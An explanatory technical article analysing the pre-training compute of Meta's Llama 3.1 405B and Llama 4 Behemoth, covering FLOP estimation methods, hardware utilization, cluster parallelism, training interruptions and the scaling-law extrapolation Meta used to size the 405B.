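# Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth: what Meta's two largest Llama training runs show about compute after GPT-4

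## What are these two models, and how is training compute counted?

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Meta released it in July 2024 and let anyone download it. It has 405 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. In pre-training, a long phase, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then tunes it using examples, human preferences and reinforcement learning. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training run in unusual detail and puts its pre-training compute at 3.8×10^25 arithmetic operations, almost 50 times that of the largest Llama 2 model.

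Llama 4 Behemoth was to be the 405B's larger successor. The main public source on it is Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the release of two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed Behemoth while it was still in training. Meta had already used Behemoth as a "teacher" for distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output probabilities of a larger one. Meta gave no compute total for Behemoth, but the figures it published imply about 5.2×10^25 operations, roughly a third more than the 405B. No public release is known.

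The events from Llama 2 to the preview span 21 months:

- July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2, pre-trained on 1.8 trillion tokens.
- April 2024: Meta releases the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.
- July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1, including the 405B, and publishes the technical paper.
- April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4 Scout and Maverick and previews Behemoth.

### Two ways to count

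Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Meta often writes "FLOPs" for the total count and "TFLOPs" for trillions of operations per second, which can be confusing.

One way to estimate the total starts from the model and its data:

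training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Almost all the work in a transformer, the network design behind these models, is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about 4 because it needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the correction to the layer's own parameters. Together, the two passes take about 6 operations per parameter per token.

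The formula leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, because that compute grows with the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. For short texts the omission is small. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula with a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the formula's result. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, includes a similar check for the 405B. Its detailed count, which accounts for a late stage of training on very long texts, is 4.06×10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.8×10^25 from the formula. An error of 6 or 7% is harmless for most purposes, but it matters more when two runs differ by only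 about a third.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak rate per chip × share of the peak achieved

Erben and colleagues prefer this version for regulators because it needs no knowledge of the model's design. A cloud provider can confirm how many chips ran, and for how long, without seeing a developer's secrets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, has the opposite preference. According to *Estimation*, its guide to the database, it counts operations from parameters and data whenever it can, since outsiders usually have to guess the achieved share. The two preferences are compatible because a regulator can demand the utilization logs and an outside analyst can't.

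### Utilization, and an example by both methods

The achieved share is called model FLOP utilization (MFU). It equals the number of tokens the system processes per second, multiplied by the operations that the model requires per token, and divided by the theoretical peak of the chips. MFU falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Engineers also often save memory by having chips discard intermediate results and recompute them later. This keeps the chips busy but does not raise MFU, which counts only the operations that the model requires.

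Erben and colleagues give a usual MFU range of 20 to 60% for language models. Meta reached 38 to 43% with the 405B. Newer hardware does not guarantee a high MFU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300 chips. Someone who knows the chips and the training time but has to guess the MFU can therefore misestimate the training compute by a factor of two, even with a reasonable guess.

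A small model makes a convenient test of the two methods. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the company trained this model of about 3 billion parameters on 11.2 trillion tokens, using 384 Nvidia H100 chips for 24 days. *Bluesky Thread* (2025), which transcribes the company's training chart, gives the exact size as 3.08 billion parameters and the MFU as 29.43%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers as 989.4 trillion FLOP/s.

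From parameters and tokens:

6 × (3.08×10^9) × (11.2×10^12) ≈ 2.07×10^23 FLOP

From chips and time, with 86,400 seconds to the day:

384 × 24 × 86,400 × (989.4×10^12) × 0.2943 ≈ 2.32×10^23 FLOP

The hardware figure is 12% higher. The same chart gives a throughput of 14,000 tokens per second per chip, which comes to 11.1 trillion tokens over the whole run. That is almost exactly the number Hugging Face states, so the gap comes from the number of operations counted per token. The likely reason is that the common MFU formula, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* takes from Google's PaLM model, adds an attention term to the 6 operations per parameter, while the shortcut does not.

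### Number formats

A chip's peak rate depends on how many bits it uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8, and an H100 can do about twice as many FP8 operations per second as BF16 operations. But FP8 represents numbers less precisely, which can make training unstable.

An MFU figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which peak it was divided by. An H100 that achieves 400 trillion useful FLOP/s has an MFU of about 40% against its BF16 peak and about 20% against its FP8 peak. Current practice varies. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) uses the peak for whichever format the training run used, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses the BF16 peak throughout. The choice matters for Meta's two runs because Meta quotes a BF16 utilization for the 405B but trained Behemoth in FP8.

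Epoch AI counts operations equally at any numerical precision, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to a model's training compute as a 16-bit one. Switching to FP8 may let a developer perform more FLOP on the same chips in the same time, but the formula gives the same total for the same parameters and tokens.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The 405B is a dense model, meaning every token passes through all of its parameters. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks one or a few of them for each token. Meta explains this design using Maverick, whose MoE layers each have 128 routed experts and one shared expert. Each token goes to the shared expert and one of the routed experts. All 400 billion of Maverick's parameters must be held in memory, but only 17 billion are active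 for a given token.

Only active parameters belong in the formula, because an expert that the router skips does no computation for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. Using Maverick's total parameter count would overstate its training compute more than twentyfold. For Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters out of nearly two trillion, the error would be about sevenfold. Behemoth has almost five times as many parameters as the 405B, but it could need only about a third more compute because most of its parameters are inactive for any given token.

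The same number of FLOP doesn't necessarily produce the same quality in both designs. In 2025 Meta held that an MoE model reaches higher quality than a dense one for the same training compute. A year earlier it had chosen a dense design for the 405B because it expected training to be more stable. FLOP counts are therefore a fair way to compare the effort behind the two runs, but a less reliable guide to what that effort should have produced.

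### Compute-optimal training

The formula depends only on the product of parameters and tokens, so a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. Training is compute-optimal when the split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for that compute, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, described the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens as

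L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are positive constants that they fitted to their training runs. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. With the budget fixed, more of one means less of the other, so the loss has a minimum somewhere in between. The team also looked for that minimum directly. They took nine fixed budgets, trained models of different sizes at each, and plotted the final loss against size. Each curve, which they call an IsoFLOP curve, had a clear valley.

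Hoffmann and colleagues overturned the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded that with ten times the compute a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that both should grow about equally, by a little over threefold each. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all their runs, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. To test their finding, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as their older model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

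The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, SmolLM3's compute budget should have trained a model of about 42 billion parameters on about 830 billion tokens. Hugging Face instead trained SmolLM3 on about 3,600 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and developers deliberately overtrain small models because they take less compute to run. Meta did the same with the smaller Llama 3 models, but it sized the 405B to be close to compute-optimal.

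### The GPT-4 baseline and the grades of evidence

Measuring growth in training compute after GPT-4 requires a figure for GPT-4 itself, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has not published one, and the commonly used figure of about 2×10^25 FLOP is an outside estimate. Epoch AI estimates 2.1×10^25 FLOP from the training hardware and duration, and marks the estimate as low-precision. Epoch AI's guide lists GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate based on secondhand reporting, and gives such estimates a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 31 in either direction.

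A rough check suggests that the central value is at least plausible. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, those chips would need 31 days to perform 2.1×10^25 FLOP. At one third of that peak they would need about three months, which is within the two to four months that large training runs have typically lasted in recent years. The check is weak, because the chip count is hearsay and the one third is a guess.

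The 405B figure has a much better pedigree, and the difference is one of kind. Evidence about these runs comes in three grades:

| Grade | Where the figure comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Meta stated it | 3.8×10^25 FLOP for the 405B |
| Derived | Someone calculated it from what Meta stated | About 5.2×10^25 FLOP for Behemoth |
| Reported | Unnamed sources told it to the press or to analysts | About 25,000 A100 chips for GPT-4 |

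"Disclosed" figures come from the developer, not from outside measurement. For the 405B, Meta stated enough for readers to check that its numbers are consistent: 6 times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens is about 3.8×10^25. A derived figure is only as precise as its least precise input, which for Behemoth is the amount of data, given by Meta as "more than 30 trillion tokens". Epoch AI arrives at the same 5.2×10^25 for Behemoth and calls its estimate preliminary. The GPT-4 baseline is weaker than either figure because it is calculated from reported inputs and can't be more reliable than they are.

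## What did Meta disclose about the Llama 3.1 405B run?

Meta pre-trained the 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and reports a total of 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Most of what the public knows about the run comes from Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta's model card also gives the number of GPU-hours. With both documents, outsiders can check the compute total from the hardware as well as from the parameters and data.

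### The data and the stages of training

Meta gathered text with knowledge up to the end of 2023, much of it from the web, and removed duplicates and low-quality pages. About half of the tokens in the final mix were general knowledge, 25% were mathematics and reasoning, 17% were code and 8% were multilingual text. Meta also changed the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. On a sample of English, the new one averages 3.94 characters per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2. Compute depends on the number of tokens, so Meta could train on about a quarter more English text with the same compute.

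Pre-training began with short sequences and small batches. A batch is the text the model processes between parameter updates. Small batches keep training stable early on, but larger ones make better use of the hardware, so Meta increased the batch size during the run. It started at 4 million tokens, doubled after 252 million tokens of training, and doubled again, to 16 million, after 2.87 trillion. At those sizes, the whole run comes to about 1.1 million updates. Meta saw few sudden jumps in the loss and never had to intervene to correct divergence. This saved compute, because recovering from divergence usually means returning to an earlier saved state and repeating the work.

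Meta then ran a long-context stage, which used about 800 billion tokens to raise the length of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six increments. Meta increased the length again only when the model had regained its scores on short texts and could find a single planted fact anywhere in a text of the current length. Meta left this stage until late because the compute for attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

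The run ended with annealing, in which Meta lowered the learning rate to zero, gave more weight to very high-quality data and averaged several saved versions of the model. Meta says this stage used 40 million tokens, which is probably an error. At 16 million tokens per batch, that would be fewer than three steps, hardly enough to lower the learning rate gradually. Meta used 40 billion tokens when it tested annealing on the 8B model. Even 40 billion would be only 0.3% of the run, so the discrepancy barely affects the compute total.

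Meta also leaves unclear whether the 15.6 trillion training tokens include the 800 billion used for long-context training. In one passage, Meta describes pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens with the short context window, followed by the long-context stage. Read literally, this means the 800 billion are additional, which raises total compute by 5%, to about 4.0×10^25 FLOP. Elsewhere, Meta places long-context training in "the final stages of pre-training", which suggests that the 15.6 trillion include it.

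### The cluster

Meta trained the 405B on at most two thirds of the GPUs in a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. Each server holds eight GPUs, connected by NVLink, Nvidia's fast short-range connection. Two servers make a rack, 192 racks make a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods in one building make the cluster. Ordinary Ethernet hardware links the servers, using a protocol that lets one machine write directly into another's memory.

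Within a pod, every GPU can send data at full speed at the same time, but the links between pods can carry only about a seventh of the traffic that the GPUs could generate. A run on 16,384 GPUs needs at least six pods, so Meta had to divide the work to send as little data as possible between them.

### Four ways to divide the work

The model doesn't fit on one chip. At 16 bits each, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also has to store the corrections to the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the intermediate results of each layer. Meta therefore combined four methods:

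- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so that several GPUs compute parts of the same multiplication.
- Context parallelism splits a long text into segments and gives each GPU some of the segments.
- Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of layers into stages. One group of GPUs computes the early layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers.
- Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different share of the batch. The groups combine their corrections at the end of every step. Meta's version also divides the optimizer's data among the groups to save memory.

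Meta nested the methods in that order, with tensor parallelism innermost. GPUs that share a single matrix multiplication have to exchange results inside every layer and can do little else while they wait, so Meta kept each such group of eight within one server. Data parallelism is outermost because it tolerates delay best. A GPU can fetch the parameters it will need next, or send finished corrections, while it keeps computing, so these messages can cross the slow links between pods and slow training the least.

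In the main configuration, eight GPUs shared each layer and the pipeline had 16 stages, so 128 GPUs worked on one copy of the model. Meta ran 128 of these data-parallel groups, each on its own share of the batch, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. Context parallelism, which splits each text across GPUs, was unnecessary for short texts. For the longest ones, Meta split each text 16 ways and cut the number of data-parallel groups from 128 to 8.

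| GPUs | Tokens per sequence | Tensor × context × pipeline × data | TFLOP/s per GPU | BF16 MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 8 × 1 × 16 × 64 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 8 × 1 × 16 × 128 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 8 × 16 × 16 × 8 | 380 | 38% |

The rate per GPU fell from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s when Meta doubled the number of GPUs, and the pipeline explains most of it. At the start of each step the GPUs with the later layers have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and at the end the GPUs with the final layers' neighbours fall idle in turn. Engineers call this idle time a bubble. Its ratio to the time spent computing is

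(P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of GPUs along the pipeline, V is the number of separate blocks of layers that each one holds, and M is the number of small portions into which the group cuts its share of the batch. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens when it doubled the GPUs, so each group's share fell from 32 sequences to 16. With fewer portions to keep the pipeline full, the GPUs waited longer. Twice as many chips delivered about 1.86 times the throughput.

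Meta planned 128 layers for the 405B but reduced them to 126 to balance the load across the pipeline, according to *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Meta's engineers. The GPUs at the front of the pipeline were short of memory, and those at the back had extra work because they also computed the final prediction, so Meta removed one layer from each end.

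In a 2024 talk at @Scale, Meta's engineering conference, the company's engineers said the run's computing rate per GPU was almost three times that of Llama 2. Most of that gain came from the chips, because the H100's peak 16-bit speed is 3.2 times that of the A100s used for Llama 2. Meta's achievement was keeping utilization roughly steady across many more GPUs.

### Checking the total

The count from parameters and tokens, 3.79×10^25 FLOP before rounding, matches Meta's total. But Meta may well have used the same formula, in which case the match shows only that Meta multiplied correctly. The GPU-hours offer a more independent check. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, which reproduces Meta's model card, gives these figures:

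| Model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million |
| Total | 39.3 million |

Meta gives the same numbers in the copy of the card on Microsoft's Azure service. Some press accounts attribute all 39.3 million GPU-hours to the largest model. Notebookcheck, a computer-review site, did this and also gave the training data as 16.55 trillion tokens, which is the amount Meta's scaling law recommended, not the amount Meta used. If the largest model had taken all 39.3 million GPU-hours, the average rate would have been only 269 TFLOP/s per GPU, about 27% of the H100's peak, so the error makes Meta look much less efficient than it was.

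With the right row, the average is

(3.8×10^25) / (30.84×10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 342×10^12 FLOP/s per GPU

That is 342 TFLOP/s, or 35% of the peak, and 14% below the 400 TFLOP/s that Meta reports for steady running. Two things can explain the difference.

The obvious one is downtime. The GPUs remain occupied while engineers restart a job or replace a server, so those hours count toward the 30.84 million even though no training happens. Meta reports that more than 90% of elapsed time was spent on useful training, a measure it calls effective training time. A loss of 10% would lower the average from 400 to 360 TFLOP/s.

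The rest probably comes from attention, as in the SmolLM3 example, since Meta takes its definition of MFU from the PaLM paper. In its instructions for a benchmark based on the 405B, Nvidia counts 2.17×10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65×10^12 per token. That is about 9% more than the formula's 2.43×10^12. If Meta counts the same way, its 400 TFLOP/s is about 367 by the formula, and an effective training time of 93% lowers the average to 342.

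The detailed count by Erben and colleagues gives nearly the same result. Their 4.06×10^25 FLOP, spread over 30.84 million GPU-hours, works out to 366 TFLOP/s, which is 91% of 400. Neither calculation is exact, because the stretch on 8,192 GPUs ran faster than 400 TFLOP/s, the long-context stage ran slower, and Meta doesn't state how many hours it spent on each. But the totals derived from the chips and from the model agree to within the known losses, a check no outsider can make for GPT-4.

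Meta doesn't define the GPU-hours precisely. The card describes them as the total GPU time "required for training each model", which could include post-training or abandoned attempts. The card's link to a methodology doesn't settle this, because it leads to a paper that appears to be about Google, as mrchrisadams pointed out in the Hugging Face forum question *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*. But downtime and attention already account for the gap between 342 and 400, so little of the 30.84 million hours is left for anything besides pre-training.

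### How long the run took

Dividing 30.84 million GPU-hours by 16,384 GPUs gives 1,882 hours, or about 78 days. This is a minimum because, according to Chu and colleagues, Meta increased the number of GPUs in steps during pre-training, and the same GPU-hours take longer on fewer GPUs. If Meta had used a fifth of the GPU-hours on 8,192 GPUs, for example, the run would have taken 94 days. Chu and colleagues describe the duration only as "several months".

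*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a 54-day snapshot in which Meta recorded interruptions. Some later accounts give 54 days as the length of the whole run, including *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures. The run could not have finished that quickly. Even without a pause, 16,384 GPUs at 400 TFLOP/s would perform about 3.06×10^25 FLOP in 54 days, a fifth less than the run's total. To finish in that time, each GPU would have needed almost 500 TFLOP/s, well above any rate Meta reports. The snapshot covers about 69% of the run's GPU-hours if all 16,384 GPUs were in use throughout.

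### Interruptions

During the 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for software upgrades or configuration or data changes. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovering from interruptions, gives 2.7 hours between failures for the Llama 3 job, close to the 2.8-hour average for all stops, including planned ones.

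The individual GPUs were fairly reliable. The 419 unexpected interruptions work out to one per 51,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six years of work by a single GPU. But all 16,384 GPUs have to finish each step before any can begin the next, so one broken GPU can stop the whole run. Larger runs should therefore stop more often unless the hardware improves. *TrainMover* also cites another Meta publication, which reported 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job 16 times larger would stop every half hour. The 405B run did about five times better than that.

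Meta's breakdown of the causes contains a small error, which the following version corrects:

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5.0% |
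| Other or unknown | 9 | 2.1% |

Meta attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives their share as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The counts are more reliable than the percentages, because they add up to exactly 419, while the percentages add up to only 94.9%. The error carries over into Meta's text, which attributes 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions to GPU problems of all kinds, when the correct share is 64%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* and Notebookcheck both repeat the 30.1%. Meta also says that about 78% of the unexpected interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, which agrees with the counts if network faults, software bugs and outside dependencies are left out of the hardware total.

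The job stopped 466 times in 54 days, so an effective training time above 90% means that recovery was quick. Ten percent of 54 days is about 130 hours, so each stop took up less than 17 minutes on average. Meta's system regularly saved checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can resume, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Meta also made checkpoints faster to save and jobs faster to start, and it built tools that record every exchange between GPUs so that engineers can see which one stalled.

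Some problems slowed the run without stopping it. A GPU that slowed down but kept working could hold up thousands of others, and the delay could look like a slow network. Midday heat changed the GPUs' clock speeds enough to vary throughput by 1 or 2% over the day. When all the GPUs paused or resumed together, power use across the data center could jump by tens of megawatts, and Meta expected this to remain a problem for larger models.

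Other operators have since reported less downtime. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) includes data from a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which reached 95 to 97% effective training time with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The 405B run had about 3.8, counting only unexpected interruptions on its 2,048 servers. ByteDance's ByteRobust system reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. If Meta had reached 97% at the same speed, it would have saved a few percent of its GPU-hours. The interruptions that remain can be the hardest to handle automatically. In the 32,000-GPU job, seven faulty servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors, some of which took engineers several days to trace.

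### What the total leaves out

The 3.8×10^25 FLOP figure covers one successful pass through the pre-training text. When a GPU fails, the system repeats the steps since the last checkpoint. This adds to the GPU-hours but not to the FLOP total, because the formula counts each token only once.

Meta also gives no compute total for post-training, which it did in six rounds. In each round, it collected new human judgments of the model's answers, fine-tuned the model on good examples, and then applied direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To get the good examples, Meta typically had the current model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and a separate reward model pick the best. Meta reports 8,500 to 9,000 fine-tuning steps for its largest models, but outsiders can't calculate the total compute without the batch size and the amount of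 text generated. Meta deliberately chose a fairly simple procedure. It found that direct preference optimization took less compute than PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and worked better.

Before the run, Meta trained a series of small models, using between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, to choose the size of the 405B. Even the largest needed less than 1/3,800 of the final run's compute, so a hundred models that large would add less than 3%. Meta also trained models to compare data mixtures, and trained separate components for images, video and speech. It doesn't give a compute total for any of this work.

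The two smaller released models, the 8B and 70B, together took 8.46 million GPU-hours, 27% as many as the 405B. By the formula, with about 15 trillion tokens each, they needed about 7×10^24 FLOP, or 18% of the 405B's total. They therefore averaged fewer operations per GPU-hour than the 405B.

These omissions don't make 3.8×10^25 wrong as a measure of pre-training, but they mean it understates the total compute Meta needed to produce the model, by an amount that only Meta knows. Developers and databases also commonly count only pre-training, so it remains the right figure for comparing training runs.

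Meta didn't publish the cost of the run. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on compute, it assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, around a market rate of about $2. At those prices, 30.84 million GPU-hours would cost between $46 million and $93 million to rent, or $62 million at the market rate. Meta used its own cluster, so these figures don't show what it paid. To estimate an owner's costs, Epoch AI instead spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, then adds 23% for the network and the cost of electricity. Neither method includes the salaries of the people who built the model.

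## How did Meta choose the size of the 405B model, and did its forecast hold?

Meta had a fixed budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP to divide between parameters and tokens. Because one full-scale run would use the whole budget, Meta trained many small models, found the best size at each of ten small budgets, and extended the pattern to a budget 3,800 times larger than the largest it had tested. This gave a recommended size of 402 billion parameters. Meta also used the small models to forecast the finished model's benchmark scores, and published the result for one benchmark.

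### The scaling-law experiments

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the method, which follows the IsoFLOP approach of Hoffmann and colleagues:

1. Meta chose ten compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP.
2. At each budget it trained models of several sizes. Across all budgets, they ranged from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Larger models got fewer tokens, so that every run at a given budget used the same compute.
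3. It measured each model's loss on text held out from training, and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget. It took the lowest point of the parabola as the compute-optimal model.
4. It plotted the optimal number of tokens against compute and fitted a power law through the ten points.

In each run, the learning rate rose for 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. If the decay ended when training did, as is usual, Meta avoided the scheduling mistake that misled Kaplan and colleagues.

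The power law is

N*(C) = A · C^α

where C is the compute budget and N* is the optimal number of training tokens. (In the loss formula given earlier, N means parameters, and A and α are different constants.) Meta's text gives α = 0.53 and A = 0.29. According to Meta, extending this law to 3.8×10^25 FLOP suggests a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

### Why the printed constants give a different answer

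Anyone who puts Meta's constants into Meta's formula gets a much smaller number:

0.29 × (3.8×10^25)^0.53 ≈ 10.5×10^12

That is 10.5 trillion tokens, 37% less than Meta's figure of 16.55 trillion. Matching Meta's figure with A = 0.29 requires an exponent of about 0.538.

The label on Meta's plot of the fit gives more precise constants, α = 0.537 and A = 0.299. With those values the formula gives 16.3 trillion tokens, and the small remaining gap is within rounding. So the text seems to have cut off the third digit of each constant. Rounding to 0.54 and 0.30 would have been no better, since the formula then gives 19.5 trillion.

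Two digits aren't enough because the exponent applies to an enormous number. At Meta's budget, adding 0.01 to the exponent multiplies the forecast by 1.8. But this exaggerates the forecast's uncertainty because it keeps A fixed. A is the height of the line at a budget of one FLOP, far below any real training run, so a steeper line through the same ten points would have a lower A. If the line pivots around the middle of Meta's measured budgets, adding 0.01 to the exponent raises the forecast by about 13%, and adding 0.03 raises it by more than 40%.

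Meta doesn't explain one smaller mismatch. By the usual formula, 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens need 3.99×10^25 FLOP, which is 5% over the budget. Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which fits the budget. In a newsletter on new research, dblalock (2024) therefore called the 405B slightly undertrained relative to Meta's own scaling results.

### Forty tokens per parameter or twenty?

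Meta's recommendation works out to 41 tokens per parameter, and it used 39 for the model it trained. Both ratios are about twice the 20 usually taken from the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues.

Most of the difference comes from extrapolation. In Meta's law, the optimal number of tokens grows as C^0.537 and the optimal number of parameters as C^0.463, so the ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^0.074, or by two thirds for every thousandfold increase in compute. The law gives about 13 tokens per parameter at the smallest compute budget Meta tested and 23 at the largest, and it reaches 40 only far beyond that range. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both tokens and parameters, which keeps the ratio nearly constant.

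Their loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, shows what determines the exponent. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and the optimal number of tokens then grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, this exponent is 0.5. Meta's 0.537 means that α is about 16% larger than β. The part of the loss that comes from having too few parameters then shrinks faster with scale than the part that comes from having too little data, so a growing budget should go increasingly to data.

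These constants depend on the training text. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), which adds data quality to the formula, notes that filtering out noise can lower the loss for the same compute, and that a billion good tokens may be worth far more than a billion noisy or redundant ones. Meta's cleaned mix had large shares of code and mathematics, and there was no particular reason to expect it to have the same optimum as the text DeepMind used. But Meta published the experiment for only one mix, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the data.

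The way researchers count parameters can also affect the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts published for the Chinchilla experiments differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives. Refitting the law with the different counts left the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, which shifted the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. When they instead added the same number to every count, the ratio rose or fell with compute, because a fixed amount is a larger share of a small model's count.

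Leaving out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, has a similar effect. Meta's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so even with 512 numbers per token the table would hold 65 million parameters, more than Meta's entire smallest model. Meta probably left the table out when it counted the parameters in its small models, but it doesn't say so.

The fitting method may matter most. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered the data points from Meta's published chart. They fitted parabolas, as Meta did, and got an exponent of 0.5368, which matches Meta's plot. They then fitted the full loss formula to all the points at once. Compared with this fit, the parabolas overestimated the optimal number of tokens at Meta's budget by about 60%.

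A parabola is symmetric around its lowest point, but a real loss curve usually isn't, so the bottom of the fitted parabola can miss the true optimum. The error gets worse when most of the tested models lie on one side of the optimum, which happens easily because nobody knows the optimum in advance. If the tested sizes are off-center by the same factor at every budget, the fitted line moves up or down but keeps its slope. If they drift further off-center as the budget grows, the slope changes too, and the error grows with the length of the extrapolation. Czech and colleagues see signs of both problems in Meta's curves. When they removed off-center points and budgets where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum, the two methods nearly agreed.

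The Chinchilla experiments themselves show how much a refit can change. Hoffmann and colleagues published constants for the full loss formula, and Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling a replication attempt* refitted the formula to data reconstructed from their paper. Applied to Meta's budget, the two versions differ by a factor of eight in tokens per parameter:

| Basis, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
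|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's stated extrapolation | 402 billion | 16.55 trillion | 41 |
| The model Meta trained | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Rule of 20 tokens per parameter | 563 billion | 11.3 trillion | 20 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula | 213 billion | 29.7 trillion | 139 |
| Epoch AI's refit of the same experiments | 619 billion | 10.2 trillion | 17 |
| Czech and colleagues' fit to Meta's experiments | about 620 billion | about 10 trillion | about 16 |

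The last four rows are calculations from the published laws and, for Czech and colleagues, from the 60% overestimate. The last two agree closely, even though they rest on experiments by different companies using different text. They suggest that Meta's preference for more data came at least partly from the parabolas.

But I wouldn't treat 16 as the true ratio. Czech and colleagues assume that the loss formula has the right form, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that the optimal model sizes from two forms of the law agreed only over a fairly narrow range of compute. Even if the form is right, several sets of constants may fit equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that which set the researcher gets then depends on the optimizer. dblalock also saw a slight curve in Meta's plot of the ten optima, which would point the other way, toward even more tokens per parameter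 at high compute.

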